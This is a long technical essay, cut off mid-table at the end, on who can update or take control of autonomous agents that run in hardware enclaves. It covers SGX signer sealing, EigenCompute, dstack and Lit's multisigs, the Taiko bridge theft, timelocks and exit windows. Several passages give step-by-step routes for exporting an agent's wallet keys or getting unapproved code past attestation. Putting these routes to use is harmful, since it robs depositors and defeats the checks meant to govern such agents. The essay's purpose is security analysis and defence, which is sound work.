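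An agent's independence depends heavily on who has physical access to the machine. An operator who runs the agent on their own server can carry out any of these attacks that the server is vulnerable to. In a large cloud data center, guards and access controls keep out the operator but not the provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access.

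A standard TDX quote does not show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a quote that looks as if it came from Google's data center. Microsoft's attestation does include a signature showing that a machine runs in its cloud. Intel has published a similar mechanism that any hosting company could use to vouch for its own processors, but the tools for it were not available when the engineer wrote.

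As a stricter remedy, Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors in secure places and refusing secrets to all others. For an immutable image, this brings back the original problem. Someone who can add processors to the list can add one they physically control and extract the keys there, which gives them update control even though the list of approved code is frozen. If nobody can add processors, the agent is in effect chip-bound with spares, and it stops running when the last listed processor fails.

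Guarding the building doesn't help against attacks that need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and modify protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

### What a fixed agent can do after an attack

An immutable image can respond to an attack only in ways that its developer wrote before launch. If the keys are portable, the operator can start the same program on hardware that the attack doesn't affect. But moving doesn't help if an attacker has already copied the wallet key, because the copied key still works. The agent also needs code that creates a new wallet and moves the money there before the attacker takes it.

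An agent bound to a chip can't move. At best, it can return the deposits, and only if its code already contains a function for this.

Either response needs a trigger. The agent could watch its machine's trust status and act when it drops, but this would not have worked against TEE.fail, which succeeded on machines with the highest status. A person with an emergency button could respond to news of an attack. If the button can only return each deposit to the address it came from, its holder can halt the agent but can't direct it. A button that could send the money to any address would give its holder control of the wallet.

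### Van Loon v. Treasury

A US appeals court has drawn a similar line between code that someone can change and code that nobody can. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. The main statute, from 1977, allows the government to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the court had to decide whether Tornado Cash's smart contracts were property. On 26 November 2024 it ruled that the unchangeable ones were not.

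Willett, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something requires at least some control over it. Nobody could alter the contracts that pooled users' money or exclude anyone from using them. The North Korean hackers could still withdraw money under the sanctions.

The Treasury's definition of property included contracts and services. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that unchangeable software has no operator to make an agreement with. In Willett's view, the software was a tool for providing a service, not a service itself. Willett also rejected the lower court's comparison of the software to a vending machine, because a vending machine's owner can restock it, move it or unplug it, while nobody could shut down these contracts.

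The court's test was what the developers *could* do, regardless of whether they wanted to stop the hackers. Premise 1 of the argument from update paths uses the same test. Willett noted that someone can own a changeable contract in the sense that developers can disconnect it. The law firm BCLP infers that the ruling would not seem to protect the many blockchain organizations that keep some control over their networks.

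The court in *Van Loon* decided only what "property" means in a sanctions law. It left open whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the government could sanction and whether it had an interest in the contracts. It also didn't rule on the developers' responsibility for what they had released, and US prosecutors had charged two of them in a separate case. A developer who gives up control of an agent therefore can't conclude from the ruling that nobody will hold them liable for what the agent does.

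The ruling also doesn't quite fit an agent in an enclave. Tornado Cash's contracts run on a blockchain, which many independent computers maintain, so no single owner can switch them off. An approved-code list without an owner has the same protection, but the agent itself runs on a server whose owner can unplug it, which makes the agent more like the vending machine.

### Which claims an immutable image supports

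On current hardware, the developer of an agent with an immutable image can truthfully claim only that the system contains no procedure for replacing the code, not that nobody can ever alter the agent. Anyone who extracts the agent's keys can give them to different code, and so has control over updates even without such a procedure. The processor's vendor could also alter the agent, because the vendor certifies the keys that sign attestation quotes and could certify a false key.

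The claim that the operator cannot alter the agent has better support, provided that the operator can't access the hardware or influence anyone who can. An agent whose keys are tied to one chip has to run in someone else's secure data center. If the keys can move between machines, the key service must also refuse to give them to any machine the operator controls, and the operator must be unable to change that rule or the service's code.

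Even if nobody can change the image, the data center's owner can still reach the machine that holds the wallet key. The claim that no single party can alter the agent is therefore false if that owner counts as a party. The promise to give notice of changes fails in the same case, since an owner who attacked the machine would not announce it.

A fresh attestation quote, together with evidence of where the machine is, supports the claim that nobody is altering the agent now. An updatable agent can provide the same evidence. The advantage of an immutable image is that a depositor has to read the code only once, though they still have to keep up with news about the hardware.

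## Updates signed by the developer

The developer of an immutable image cannot fix anything after launch. Enclave makers expected developers to want fixes, so they provided a way for a new version of a program to inherit an old version's secrets. *Innovative Technology for Attestation and Sealing* (2013), an early paper on Intel's SGX, describes this method. The new version requests the old version's sealing key, decrypts the stored data, and encrypts it again with a key that the old version can't get. The processor has to recognize the two versions as related even though their code differs, so it checks who signed them.

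### Two ways to identify a program

Every SGX enclave has two identities. MRENCLAVE is its measurement, a hash of the code, data and memory layout it starts with. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public half of the developer's signing key, so it is the same for every program the developer signs with that key.

Each release comes with a short signed file that lists the program's measurement, a product number, a version number and some settings. According to *~$4.1M Lost* (2026), a report by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, the processor starts the enclave only if the file's signature is valid and the listed measurement matches the program the processor has loaded.

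The developer of a program that stores secrets chooses which identity the program's sealing key depends on. If the key depends on MRENCLAVE, any change to the code produces a different key, as in an immutable image. If it depends on MRSIGNER, a new program can get the key regardless of what it does, as long as it meets three conditions listed in *Intel SGX Sealing* (2017): it must have the same signer, the same product number, and a version number at least as high as the one the key belongs to.

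Intel's *Video Series* explains that the sealing key works on only one machine with either identity. So someone also has to run the newly signed program on that machine.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar choice for its Nitro enclaves. A key in AWS's key management service protects the secrets, and the key's policy determines which enclaves may use it. The policy can require a particular value of PCR0, the register that contains the hash of the enclave's image, so that only that exact image can decrypt the secrets. Or it can require a value of PCR8, which identifies the certificate that signed the image. AWS's *Set up attestation* notes that a PCR8 condition remains effective even if the image changes. This is convenient for a developer, but a depositor who has read only the old image has reason to worry.

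| | Intel SGX | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Identity by exact code | MRENCLAVE | PCR0 |
| Identity by signer | MRSIGNER, with a product number and version number | PCR8 |
| What supplies the key | The processor, on one machine only | AWS's key management service |
| Bar on older releases | The version number | None in PCR8 itself |

Nitro also allows updates without a signed image, because whoever administers the key's policy can change its conditions.

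### What version numbers prevent

The security version number in SGX protects against an operator who wants to go back to an old release. According to Intel's processor manual, this number is separate from the release number that users see. Several releases can share a security version if they are equally secure.

Suppose version 1 of an agent has a bug that lets its operator read the wallet key. The developer fixes the bug and gives version 2 a higher security version. Version 2 opens the old encrypted file and reseals the contents under its own key. If the operator then restarts version 1, version 1 can't open the new file. Without the security version, the operator could bring the bug back by restarting version 1.

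The protection is incomplete because the operator may have copied the old file before the upgrade. Version 1 can still open that copy, which contains the same wallet key. To be safe, version 2 has to create a new wallet and move the money into it.

Version numbers do not restrain the developer, who assigns them. The developer can give a program written to steal the agent's keys as high a security version as they like.

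### How a developer could export the keys

Suppose a developer also operates an SGX agent, and the agent seals its wallet key using MRSIGNER. The developer could take the wallet key like this:

1. The developer writes a short program that requests the sealing key, decrypts the agent's file and prints the wallet key.
2. They sign the program with their usual key, giving it the agent's product number and a high enough version number.
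3. They stop the agent and run the new program on the same machine. The processor finds the signature valid and supplies the sealing key.
4. They restart the published agent, and now have a copy of its wallet key on a laptop.

The interruption might last a few seconds. The agent's quotes are all valid before and after it, because the published code is running in a genuine enclave both times. The export program could also have obtained a valid quote, showing a different measurement, but requesting one would have served no purpose.

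A depositor who reads the agent's source code can see that it seals its keys to the signer, so the developer could sign new code that recovers them, but the depositor can't tell whether the developer has done so. Adding a measurement to an approved-code list on a blockchain leaves a public record, whereas the processor leaves none when it provides a sealing key.

The argument from update paths applies fully to this agent. The operator holds the signing key and can therefore determine what the agent does by choosing its next program, which need not contain a language model. Outsiders cannot even rely on the operator's good record, since they have no way to check it. If the developer were someone else, the operator would still need to persuade only that one person.

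### The Taiko theft

A theft from the blockchain network Taiko in June 2026 showed how much can depend on one signing key. Taiko is not an agent, but it relied on SGX in a similar way. It processes transactions on its own network and settles the results on Ethereum. Its bridge is a set of Ethereum contracts that hold users' assets and release them when given proof of a matching event on Taiko. On the night of 21 to 22 June, an attacker used forged proofs to take about $1.7 million from the bridge.

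The proofs came from provers, which are programs in SGX enclaves that sign statements about the state of Taiko's network. To join, a prover generated a key pair inside its enclave, put the corresponding address in its quote's report data and submitted the quote to a contract on Ethereum. The contract checked that the quote was genuine and came from an approved program and signer. If so, it registered the prover, and Taiko's contracts then accepted proofs signed with the prover's key.

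BlockSec attributes the theft to two failures, both of which the attacker needed:

- **An exposed key.** The private key that signed Taiko's enclaves was in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone who found it could sign an enclave that had Taiko's MRSIGNER.
- **A missing check.** The attestation contract did not look at the quote's attributes, the field that shows whether an enclave is running in debug mode. Debug mode lets the machine's owner read and change the enclave's memory, but it does not change MRENCLAVE.

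The attacker ran Taiko's own prover program in debug mode and used the exposed key to sign its startup file. This produced a genuine quote with the approved measurement and the approved signer. The quote also showed that debug mode was on, but the contract ignored that field and registered the prover. The attacker could then read the prover's private key from memory and sign a proof of a network state that had never existed. The bridge accepted the proof and paid out.

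QuillAudits' *Taiko Bridge $1.7M Leaked SGX Enclave Key Exploit (Explained)* (2026) gives a different account, in which the attacker built a malicious enclave program and signed it with the exposed key, without using debug mode. But if the contract compared measurements, as BlockSec reports, it should have rejected a new program, because the program's measurement would have been different. BlockSec also found the debug flag set in the quote that the attacker submitted, so its account has better support. Both firms agree that the exposed key gave the attacker the signer identity that Taiko trusted.

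On the day of the attack, Taiko blamed a flaw in how the bridge verified message proofs (quoted in The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit*, 2026). Taiko said it was preparing a full post-mortem. Its explanation covers the last stage of the attack, in which the bridge accepted messages that had no matching event on Taiko's network. BlockSec's analysis covers an earlier stage, in which the attacker became able to sign such proofs.

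An ordinary code audit may not catch a problem like this. In December 2025 OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Re-Audit* examined changes to Taiko's code and found six issues, none above low severity. An auditor can't learn from changes to contracts whether somebody has left a private key in another repository.

The thief did not have to break Intel's hardware to rob Taiko's bridge. The processor correctly reported which program was running, who had signed it and that debug mode was on. An agent whose key management service accepted any program from a given signer would be easier to rob than Taiko was, because a thief with the signing key could sign a program that exports the agent's keys and would not need debug mode. If the keys were bound to one chip, the thief would also have to run that program on the agent's machine. The developer already has the signing key, and also has the machine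 if they are the operator.

### EigenCompute

EigenCompute is an EigenLabs service that runs programs, including agents, in TDX enclaves on Google Cloud. A developer's signature has much the same effect there as MRSIGNER, which EigenCompute doesn't use. EigenCloud's *Architecture* explains that the developer signs the hash of an image and publishes it on Ethereum, and that a key management service gives the wallet keys only to an enclave running that image. In effect, the developer alone controls the approved-code list.

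To upgrade an agent, the developer builds and uploads a new image, signs an upgrade transaction and waits for the blockchain to confirm it. The platform then fetches the new image, updates the agent's settings and restarts it. According to EigenCloud's *Upgrade Process*, the new version keeps the old one's application identifier and wallet address. It also keeps the agent's stored data, which is on a separate disk that EigenCloud reattaches after the upgrade.

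The wallet stays the same because the service, like dstack's, derives the wallet's secret from the application identifier. The secret is a mnemonic, a list of 12 or 24 words from which a program can compute the private keys for its accounts on Ethereum, Solana and other blockchains. The program reads the mnemonic from an ordinary environment variable. EigenCloud's *Keys* warns developers that the mnemonic is "a plain secret" inside the enclave and that they must not log it or send it out. A new version of the program could log the mnemonic or send it out with a single line of code.

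Only someone with the developer's authentication key can therefore trigger an upgrade. It is a single private key, which the developer keeps in a place such as the macOS Keychain or the password manager 1Password.

EigenLabs also has power over the agent, because it runs the key management service. EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model* acknowledges that EigenLabs can access the service's keys and could in theory decrypt developers' encrypted settings. The same service generates the mnemonics, so EigenLabs could presumably obtain those too. This is hard to reconcile with the documentation on keys, according to which no other party can decrypt an agent's mnemonic. If EigenLabs can obtain the mnemonics, it has update control over every wallet on the platform without any developer's signature.

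EigenLabs has promised to give up this access. EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS* describes a distributed service, planned for the first quarter of 2026, that would split the secrets among several operators. At least two thirds of the operators would have to collude to recover a private key, so with nine operators it would take six. But in July 2026 the documentation still named EigenLabs as the only operator. A preview version of the documentation describes an intermediate stage in which EigenLabs runs all the nodes, so splitting the secrets among them gives little protection against EigenLabs. EigenCloud plans to add other operators in the third quarter of 2026.

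The distributed service would protect the agent from EigenLabs but not from the developer. Its operators, however many there were, would release the mnemonic to any image the developer had approved, because the service is designed to do that. EigenCloud's *Trust Guarantees* lists upgrade delays, which would give users some warning, only as a roadmap item.

EigenCloud also offers AgentKit, a product for launching what it calls a "sovereign AI agent". If such an agent uses EigenCompute's standard upgrade process, its developer can override it, so it is not sovereign in Hu, Liu and Rong's sense.

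### When a developer's signature is enough

Signed updates are popular because they are fast and familiar. A developer on EigenCompute who has a fix ready needs only a confirmed transaction and a restart to deploy it. The companies that make phone and laptop operating systems also sign their updates, and most people install them without reading the code.

A developer who can change the system can also take responsibility for it. QuillAudits reports that after the theft, Taiko paused its bridge and its Security Council carried out a fix. Neither step would have been possible if the bridge could not be changed. Taiko then refilled the bridge from its own resources and said that no user had lost funds.

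Holding a developer responsible for an update requires evidence that they made it. If the signing key leaks, anyone who has it could have signed the update. In the SGX example, outsiders never see the export program or its signature. EigenCompute provides better evidence because it permanently records every deployment on the blockchain. In *Attestable Software Versioning*, Castes and Bugnion propose including such a history in the attestation. Their extended measurement covers all the versions that led to the current program, so a user could check the earlier versions too.

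For many agents, the developer's power to update the code is not a problem. Suppose a company writes a trading agent, runs it on a rented server and gives it only the company's own money. An enclave can prevent the cloud provider from reading the agent's keys or changing its trades, except through the hardware attacks described earlier. The company has no reason to protect itself from its own updates, and customers who already trust it to manage their money may not mind them either. Such an agent can truthfully claim integrity against the host, but this is not one of the five claims of independence.

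If the developer is also the operator, only one of the five claims can be true, namely that nobody is altering the agent now. To verify that claim, an outsider would need the source code of every version that could have received the keys, as with a frozen approved-code list. The outsider would also have to trust whoever runs the key management service.

A developer who is independent of the operator can support a stronger claim that the agent is independent. For example, a software company might publish an agent that hundreds of small businesses run on their own servers. A business can't sign a new version itself, so if the software company would refuse to sign one for it, the business can truthfully tell its customers that it can't alter the agent. If the keys are also bound to the server's chip, no single party has update control, because the software company needs the business to run the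 new program. If a key management service instead releases the keys to any program the software company signs, the company could get them by running a signed program on its own machine.

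## On-chain lists of approved code controlled by several signers

A developer who holds the only signing key can approve new code alone, and on SGX the approval leaves no public trace. A smart contract can address both problems by requiring several people's signatures before it adds a measurement to the approved-code list, and by recording every addition permanently on the blockchain.

### Miller's prototype

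The computer scientist Andrew Miller built an early version of this arrangement in under 1,000 lines of code and presented it in *Dstack: speedrunning a p2p Confidential VM* (2024). Several enclaves run the same application and share one secret key. A contract on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum, controls which enclaves join and which application they run.

To join, a new enclave posts a registration message on Sepolia with its attestation quote. An enclave that already has the key checks the quote and sends the new enclave a copy of the key. No earlier enclave can check the first one, so Miller put its quote in the public source code, where an auditor could inspect it.

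The contract also stores the hash of the current application. A script in each enclave monitors the contract, and when the hash changes, it fetches the new program and loads it in place of the old one. The key stays on the machine throughout. Anyone who can change the hash can therefore replace the application on every machine at once.

Miller called the prototype provocative and listed what it still lacked. For instance, the enclaves did not yet verify quotes themselves, and Miller had not worked out how to replace the shared key. Meanwhile, Phala's developers had built their own version of the idea. The dstack project page now lists Miller as an original contributor, alongside two of the developers who described the framework in 2025.

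### From a new version to the keys

In the 2025 design, Zhou and colleagues divide the rules between two kinds of contract. A shared contract governs the key management service and the operating system that every application runs on. Each application also has its own contract, which lists the versions that may receive its keys and sets the conditions for adding another. With a multisig in charge of the application's contract, an update works like this:

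1. The developers publish the new version.
2. They submit its hash to the application's contract.
3. The designated signers approve it on the blockchain. They might be core developers, security auditors and community representatives.
4. When enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to the approved-code list.
5. The key management service, which follows the contracts, starts giving the application's keys to enclaves running the new version.

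Somebody still has to start the new version on a machine, whereas the enclaves in Miller's prototype reloaded by themselves.

The hash in step 2 covers the application's configuration file. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, this file names the program images to run and includes any startup script, and changing any field changes the hash. Phala concludes that nobody can run a new image under an old hash, which is true only if the file identifies each image by its own hash. If the file uses a label such as "latest", whoever controls the image store can put a different program behind the label without changing the file or its hash. Lit Protocol's *Chain of Trust* warns of this substitution and says that Lit identifies all its images by hash.

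Zhou and colleagues write that the rules "cannot be circumvented by any single entity, including the platform operators themselves". They treat an application's developers and administrators as possible attackers but assume that dstack's own components and contracts are sound. Whether the claim holds in practice therefore depends partly on who controls those components.

### Lit Protocol's two multisigs

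Chipotle, a service from the company Lit Protocol, manages cryptographic keys for other developers' applications. An agent on dstack would get its keys the same way Chipotle does, though Chipotle is not itself an agent. The service runs in Phala's cloud, and its contracts are on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* lists four checks that the key management service makes before it releases any keys, and two separate multisigs control the results of those checks.

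| What the service checks | Which contract lists it | Who can change the list |
|---|---|---|
| The application's configuration | Lit's application contract | 2 of 4 Lit signers |
| The physical machine | Lit's application contract | 2 of 4 Lit signers |
| The operating-system image | Phala's shared contract | 2 of 3 Phala signers |
| The key management service's own code | Phala's shared contract | 2 of 3 Phala signers |

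Two signers from Lit, or two from Phala, can probably give different code access to the keys without any signer from the other company, even though all four checks must pass.

Lit's signers can get the keys more simply. Two of them approve the hash of a program that prints the keys, and somebody starts it. The program can run on an operating system that Phala has already approved, so nobody at Phala has to agree. Lit controls both approval and deployment, since its multisig approves versions and its automated build system deploys them. Lit Protocol stresses that these are separate actions and that neither is enough alone, but the two signers might not need the build system, because they can also add their own machine to the list and start the program there.

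Phala's signers could take a less obvious route:

1. Two of them approve a modified operating-system image.
2. Phala starts that image on a machine in its cloud that is already on Lit's list.
3. The modified system reports the approved hash of Lit's application but runs a different program.
4. The key management service finds all four items on the lists and releases Lit's keys.

The third step is possible because the operating system records the application's hash. On TDX, the hardware and firmware measure only the operating system during startup, as zkSecurity's description of the process shows. dstack's published system records the correct hash, but a modified one could record a false one. *Chain of Trust* describes the service as running on AMD's SEV-SNP instead, where whoever launches the machine supplies a hash that the processor then signs. The operating system would still have to reject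 an application that did not match this hash, so a modified system could presumably make the same switch.

Phala's signers could also approve a modified key management service that ignored Lit's list. They might also be able to change the shared contract. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* puts the contract behind a proxy, which lets its owner replace the contract's code. If Phala deployed its own shared contract this way, two signers could rewrite the checks.

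These routes are inferences from the powers that the documentation gives the contract's owner, not reports of anything Phala has done. Phala says the service accepts a new application hash only if the application's owner signs for it. This is correct, but it leaves a gap because a modified operating system can reuse an old hash. Phala operates one shared contract for each blockchain, so the same two signers have this power over every application that relies on the contract.

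Lit's documentation has been inconsistent about who controls the two contracts. A mid-2026 version of Lit Protocol's *Full Verification Guide* named Lit's multisig as the administrator of both, while Lit's page on upgrades names Phala's multisig as the owner of the shared one. Lit advises readers to look up the owner on the blockchain instead of trusting its pages, and gives the command to do so.

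### The easiest path

An agent is only as independent as its easiest update path allows. To find out who can update it, an outsider has to list every path and work out the smallest group that can complete each one. The smallest of these groups sets the minimum number of people needed to update the agent. Even if Lit required all four of its signers to approve each new version, two people at Phala could still update the agent.

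An update would need signers from both companies, four in all, only if neither company could fake the other's approval. Phala's signers can approve the software that reports what Lit has approved, so their power doesn't depend on Lit's signers.

*TEE service governance and provisioning framework* (2025), a proposal on Flashbots' forum, applies similar reasoning to enclave services in general, stating that a system is "only as decentralized as its least decentralized part". It also includes an optional backup that divides a key service's master secret among administrators, who can combine their shares to recover it if every machine fails. They could also do this while the machines are working and possibly read the applications' secrets, and the list of approved code would not show it.

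The key management service could also be deceived about what is on the list, because it may read the blockchain through an outside company's server, called an RPC provider. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* warns that a malicious provider could report a false state of the blockchain, so that the service accepts code nobody approved. Phala recommends checking several independent providers, since all of them would have to be compromised or colluding for the deception to work.

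For an application set up like Lit's, the paths include at least these:

| Path | Who could complete it | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new application version | 2 of 4 Lit signers, and someone to start it | An entry in Lit's contract |
| Approve a modified operating system | 2 of 3 Phala signers, with a machine on Lit's list | An entry in Phala's contract |
| Approve a modified key management service | 2 of 3 Phala signers, and someone to start it | An entry in Phala's contract |
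| Give the key service a false copy of the list | Its RPC providers, and someone to start the code | None on the blockchain |
| Return to an old application version | Whoever can deploy Lit's service | None on the blockchain |

The number of signers who must agree is only a rough measure of how easy it is to get new code approved. Five employees with the same manager may be easier to persuade than two people from rival companies.

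### Old versions that stay on the list

Adding a new version's hash to the list does not remove the old one. Lit presents this as a convenience because, if a release goes wrong, it can redeploy an earlier version whose hash is still on the list without new approval. Reversing an upgrade under Phala's *Upgrade Procedures* also depends on the old measurements still being registered. Removing them is an optional last step of the procedure.

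Suppose version 1 of an agent has a bug that exposes the wallet key to its operator, as in the SGX example. The signers approve a corrected version 2 but leave version 1 on the list. The operator stops version 2 and starts version 1 on the same machine. The key management service finds version 1's hash on the list and releases the wallet key, since the two versions share an application identifier. The operator then uses the bug to copy the key. None of this requires a new vote or adds an entry to the application's contract.

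An operator who returns to an old version can run only code that signers once approved. But this restriction does little if the old code has a flaw that lets someone extract the key, because they can give the key to any program. One person who can deploy the service and knows about the flaw can then do what was meant to require two signers. That person may easily learn about the flaw, since the notes for a security release often explain what the release fixes.

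SGX's security version numbers are meant to prevent this kind of return, but a plain list of hashes has no order. Zhou and colleagues suggest counters that increase with each important change to an application's data, so that the application can reject an outdated copy. These counters would not stop old code from running on the newest data. An old program would accept that data and keep running, because its counter value is the highest.

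Signers can remove a flawed version from the list, which on Lit's service takes two of the four signers, just as approval does. If they remove version 1 as soon as they approve version 2, they have nothing to return to if version 2 fails. They could keep version 1 for a few days while they test version 2, but if version 2 fixes a flaw that exposes keys, each extra day gives the operator another chance to exploit that flaw. Removal stops the service from releasing keys to version 1 in future, but an enclave already running version 1 keeps its keys in memory until it stops.

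### What "no single party" means

Lit Protocol assures users that no single party, including an employee, can get new code into the production enclave. An earlier version of *On-Chain KMS* went further and said that no single party, "including Lit", could change the list. The same sentence described the list's owner as a multisig of Lit signers.

If "party" means an individual, the claim is mostly right. One Lit signer can't approve a new version, and neither can a thief who steals one signer's key. But if an organization also counts as a party, as it does in the third of the five independence claims, Lit can change the list alone. A company can tell its employees to sign and replace those who refuse. A court can order the company to make a change, and a buyer of the company would gain influence over all four signers.

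A rough calculation shows what the multisig achieves and where it stops helping. Suppose each signer has a probability p of losing their key to a thief in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The probability that thieves get at least two of four keys is

6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

With p at 1%, this comes to about 0.06%, compared with 1% for a developer who has the only key. Including the chance of losing two of Phala's three keys raises the figure to about 0.09%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that somebody gains control of Lit as a whole, by hacking it, buying it or taking it to court. The total risk is then back above 1%, and adding more Lit employees to the multisig would hardly reduce it.

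Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends a stricter arrangement for services in production than either company uses here.

| | Phala's recommendation | Lit's multisig | Phala's own multisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of signers | 5 to 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Organizations they come from | At least 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures required | At least two thirds | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

Following the recommendation could still leave one party in control. A multisig that needs four of six signatures could have five signers from the operator and one from elsewhere. To prevent this, every organization must have fewer signers than the threshold. If two organizations have three signers each and a change needs four signatures, neither can make a change alone. Each can also block every change, including an urgent fix, which is one drawback of independence.

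Even Lit's claim about individual employees needs an exception for old versions. If one employee can start a deployment, they can bring back any version still on the list without a signer's approval.

### Records, builds and review

Lit can reply that the signers work in public, whoever employs them. Anyone can read the list's history, trace each version to its source code and learn what the signers check before approving it. This reply has merit because an export program on SGX leaves no such record.

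The public record lists every approved application version and the signers' accounts that approved it. Anyone who wants to know which code could have received the keys must also read the history of Phala's contract. The record deters misuse by making it visible, but it gives no warning. *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a malicious action can take effect as soon as the last required signature arrives. Lit's multisig has no timelock, so two signers could approve an export program, run it and remove its hash in one evening. Anyone could still find the hash in the record the next morning, but only after the keys had been exported.

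Outsiders also have to connect each hash in the record to source code. Lit's signers recompute the configuration's hash and compare it with the one they are about to approve. This establishes which program images the new version will run, but not what went into them. For that, Lit relies on Sigstore, a signing system with a public log. The signature on each image shows that GitHub's build service made it from Lit's public code. Outsiders therefore have to trust GitHub's machines to have compiled the code faithfully. They would not need to if they could rebuild the images themselves and get identical files. Zhou and colleagues offer a compromise for programs that are hard to reproduce exactly. An enclave fetches and compiles the source code, and its attestation quote links the finished program to that source.

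Review by the signers is the only one of these safeguards that works before new code can get the keys. Lit expects each signer to confirm where the images came from, recompute the hash and make sure someone has reviewed the changes since the last approved release. If a hacker takes over the build system, or an engineer hides a backdoor in an update, two people have a chance to notice. Lit acknowledges that signing a hash blindly "would defeat the model". Outsiders can't tell whether that has happened, because the signature looks the same whether or not the signer did the checks. The review also offers little protection against Lit, since the reviewers are Lit's own signers.

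Outside signers would help most with that last problem. An auditor or a customers' representative with enough signatures to block a change could refuse one that Lit wanted. Lit could add such signers without new technology, because the contract's owner can be any account, including a timelock or one controlled by a vote of token holders.

Customers who do not want to depend on Lit's signers can already run their own copy of the service with their own contract and signers. A new release from Lit then takes effect only if the customer approves it. Phala's signers still have power over the operating system and the key management service, unless the customer runs those independently too. A business that runs its own copy becomes the operator, so the people who rely on its agent will want to know who its signers are.

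## Updates that take effect only after a public delay

Outsiders can rarely find out whether a multisig's signers would refuse the operator. The answer matters less if every change must be announced publicly some time before it takes effect, because people can then read the new code and withdraw their money if they dislike it. Lit's multisig has no such delay. A developer can enforce one with a timelock.

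For an agent, the timelock can be a small smart contract that owns the approved-code list. An update then goes like this:

1. The developer submits a change to the timelock, such as "add measurement B", and the blockchain records it for anyone to see.
2. The timelock holds the change until the delay has passed. The developer can cancel it in the meantime.
3. After the delay, somebody sends a second transaction, and the timelock adds B to the list.
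4. The key management service starts giving the agent's keys to version 2.

The developer can still install any program, but can no longer do it by surprise.

A timelock supports only one of the five claims of independence, that nobody can alter the agent without notice, because it doesn't change who has to agree. But it gives outsiders a guarantee for a fixed period, which a multisig can't. If the delay is 30 days and no change is pending on 1 March, no new code can get the keys through the list before 31 March, whoever the signers are and whatever anyone offers them. TEE_HEE's builders offered something similar for a single week, while a timelock renews the guarantee every day until someone submits a change.

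Several loopholes can defeat the delay. If the developer can shorten it at once, they can set it to zero and update the agent immediately, so any reduction has to wait out the old delay. Changes also need an expiry date. Otherwise the developer could submit a hostile version, let the delay run out, and install it a year later, when people have stopped watching for it. The delay also has to apply to every update path, since outsiders can count only on the shortest delay among them. For instance, a timelock on Lit's own list would give no warning of a change that Phala's signers approved.

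### Enough time to leave

A depositor who hears of an update has to work out what the new code does and then withdraw. The delay protects them only if

delay > time to notice + time to understand + time to withdraw

L2BEAT, which monitors and rates networks built on Ethereum, uses a simpler formula. *The Risk Rosette Framework* calculates the exit window, the time people actually have to withdraw before a change takes effect, as the upgrade delay minus any delays in exiting. People have to notice and understand the change within that window.

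Suppose an agent has a 7-day timelock on updates and pays withdrawals through a 3-day queue. Depositors who want their money out before an update takes effect must join the queue within four days of the announcement. If reviewing the new code takes two days, they have two days to notice the announcement. Someone who hears of it at the end of the third day has one day left and must decide with the review half done.

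The review can't start until the developer publishes the source code, because the timelock shows only a hash. If the source appears on day 4, the deadline for joining the queue has already arrived. Cautious depositors should therefore treat a hash without published source code as a reason to leave.

Withdrawal queues also get longer when many people want to leave. If the agent can pay out 10% of its deposits a day and everyone asks to withdraw when a bad update is announced, it will still hold 30% of the deposits when the new code takes effect on day 7.

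L2BEAT counts an exit window as zero unless users can still withdraw when the network's operators are offline or ignoring them. Many agents would fail this test. If the enclave program has to sign each withdrawal, an operator can announce a hostile update, switch the machine off for a week and start it again with the new version. Depositors are safer if a separate smart contract holds their money and returns it on request. Being able to pause withdrawals causes a similar problem, so L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* recommends that upgrade delays allow for the length of any pause. In the example, a pause of up to four days would use up the whole exit window.

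Even sending the withdrawal request could take time if someone tries to block it. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* estimates how long an urgent transaction might need to reach Ethereum during an attack, to decide how much time users should get to dispute false withdrawals. It allows one day for outbidding an attacker who pays to keep the transaction out and four days for network failures, eight times the upper bound that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had suggested. These are cautious figures for a rare event, but five days plus a 3-day queue is more than the seven days in the example.

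### Emergency paths

A long delay is dangerous when the current code has a serious bug. Shade Agents is a framework for building enclave agents on the NEAR blockchain. In February 2026, *Shade Agent Framework 2.0* (Hassall, 2026) announced that the previous version had known critical vulnerabilities and told users to upgrade as soon as possible. An agent with a 30-day timelock on updates would have had to run the vulnerable version for another month, when attackers knew it had vulnerabilities to look for.

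Developers therefore often add an emergency path with no delay. Suppose five of seven signers can add a measurement to the example agent's list without delay. If they approve a hostile version, it takes effect immediately, but the queue still takes three days, so the exit window is zero even for a depositor who reacts immediately. The new code could also remove the withdrawal function. IPTF, a privacy task force at the Ethereum Foundation, makes the same point about other networks, arguing that an exit the operator can remove by upgrading gives users no meaningful guarantee.

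The timelock still protects depositors, but an accurate claim would be that nobody can alter the agent without seven days' notice unless five of the seven named signers agree. The timelock was supposed to make the signers' identities less important, but whether this protection is good enough still depends on who they are.

L2BEAT's ratings take account of what the emergency signers normally do. For one network, L2BEAT lists an exit window of ten days and warns that the emergency council can upgrade with no delay. For another, it lists the window as "None" because the council that can upgrade instantly also starts the regular upgrades, so users can't expect notice of any upgrade, urgent or not.

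### L2BEAT's Stages

The most developed public standard for delays and emergency councils comes from L2BEAT's work on rollups, which are networks such as Taiko that settle their transactions on Ethereum. Like an agent's depositors, a rollup's users have assets in contracts whose code somebody may be able to replace. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sorts rollups into three stages. At Stage 0, a few organizations have full control. The requirements for the other two are as follows.

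| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
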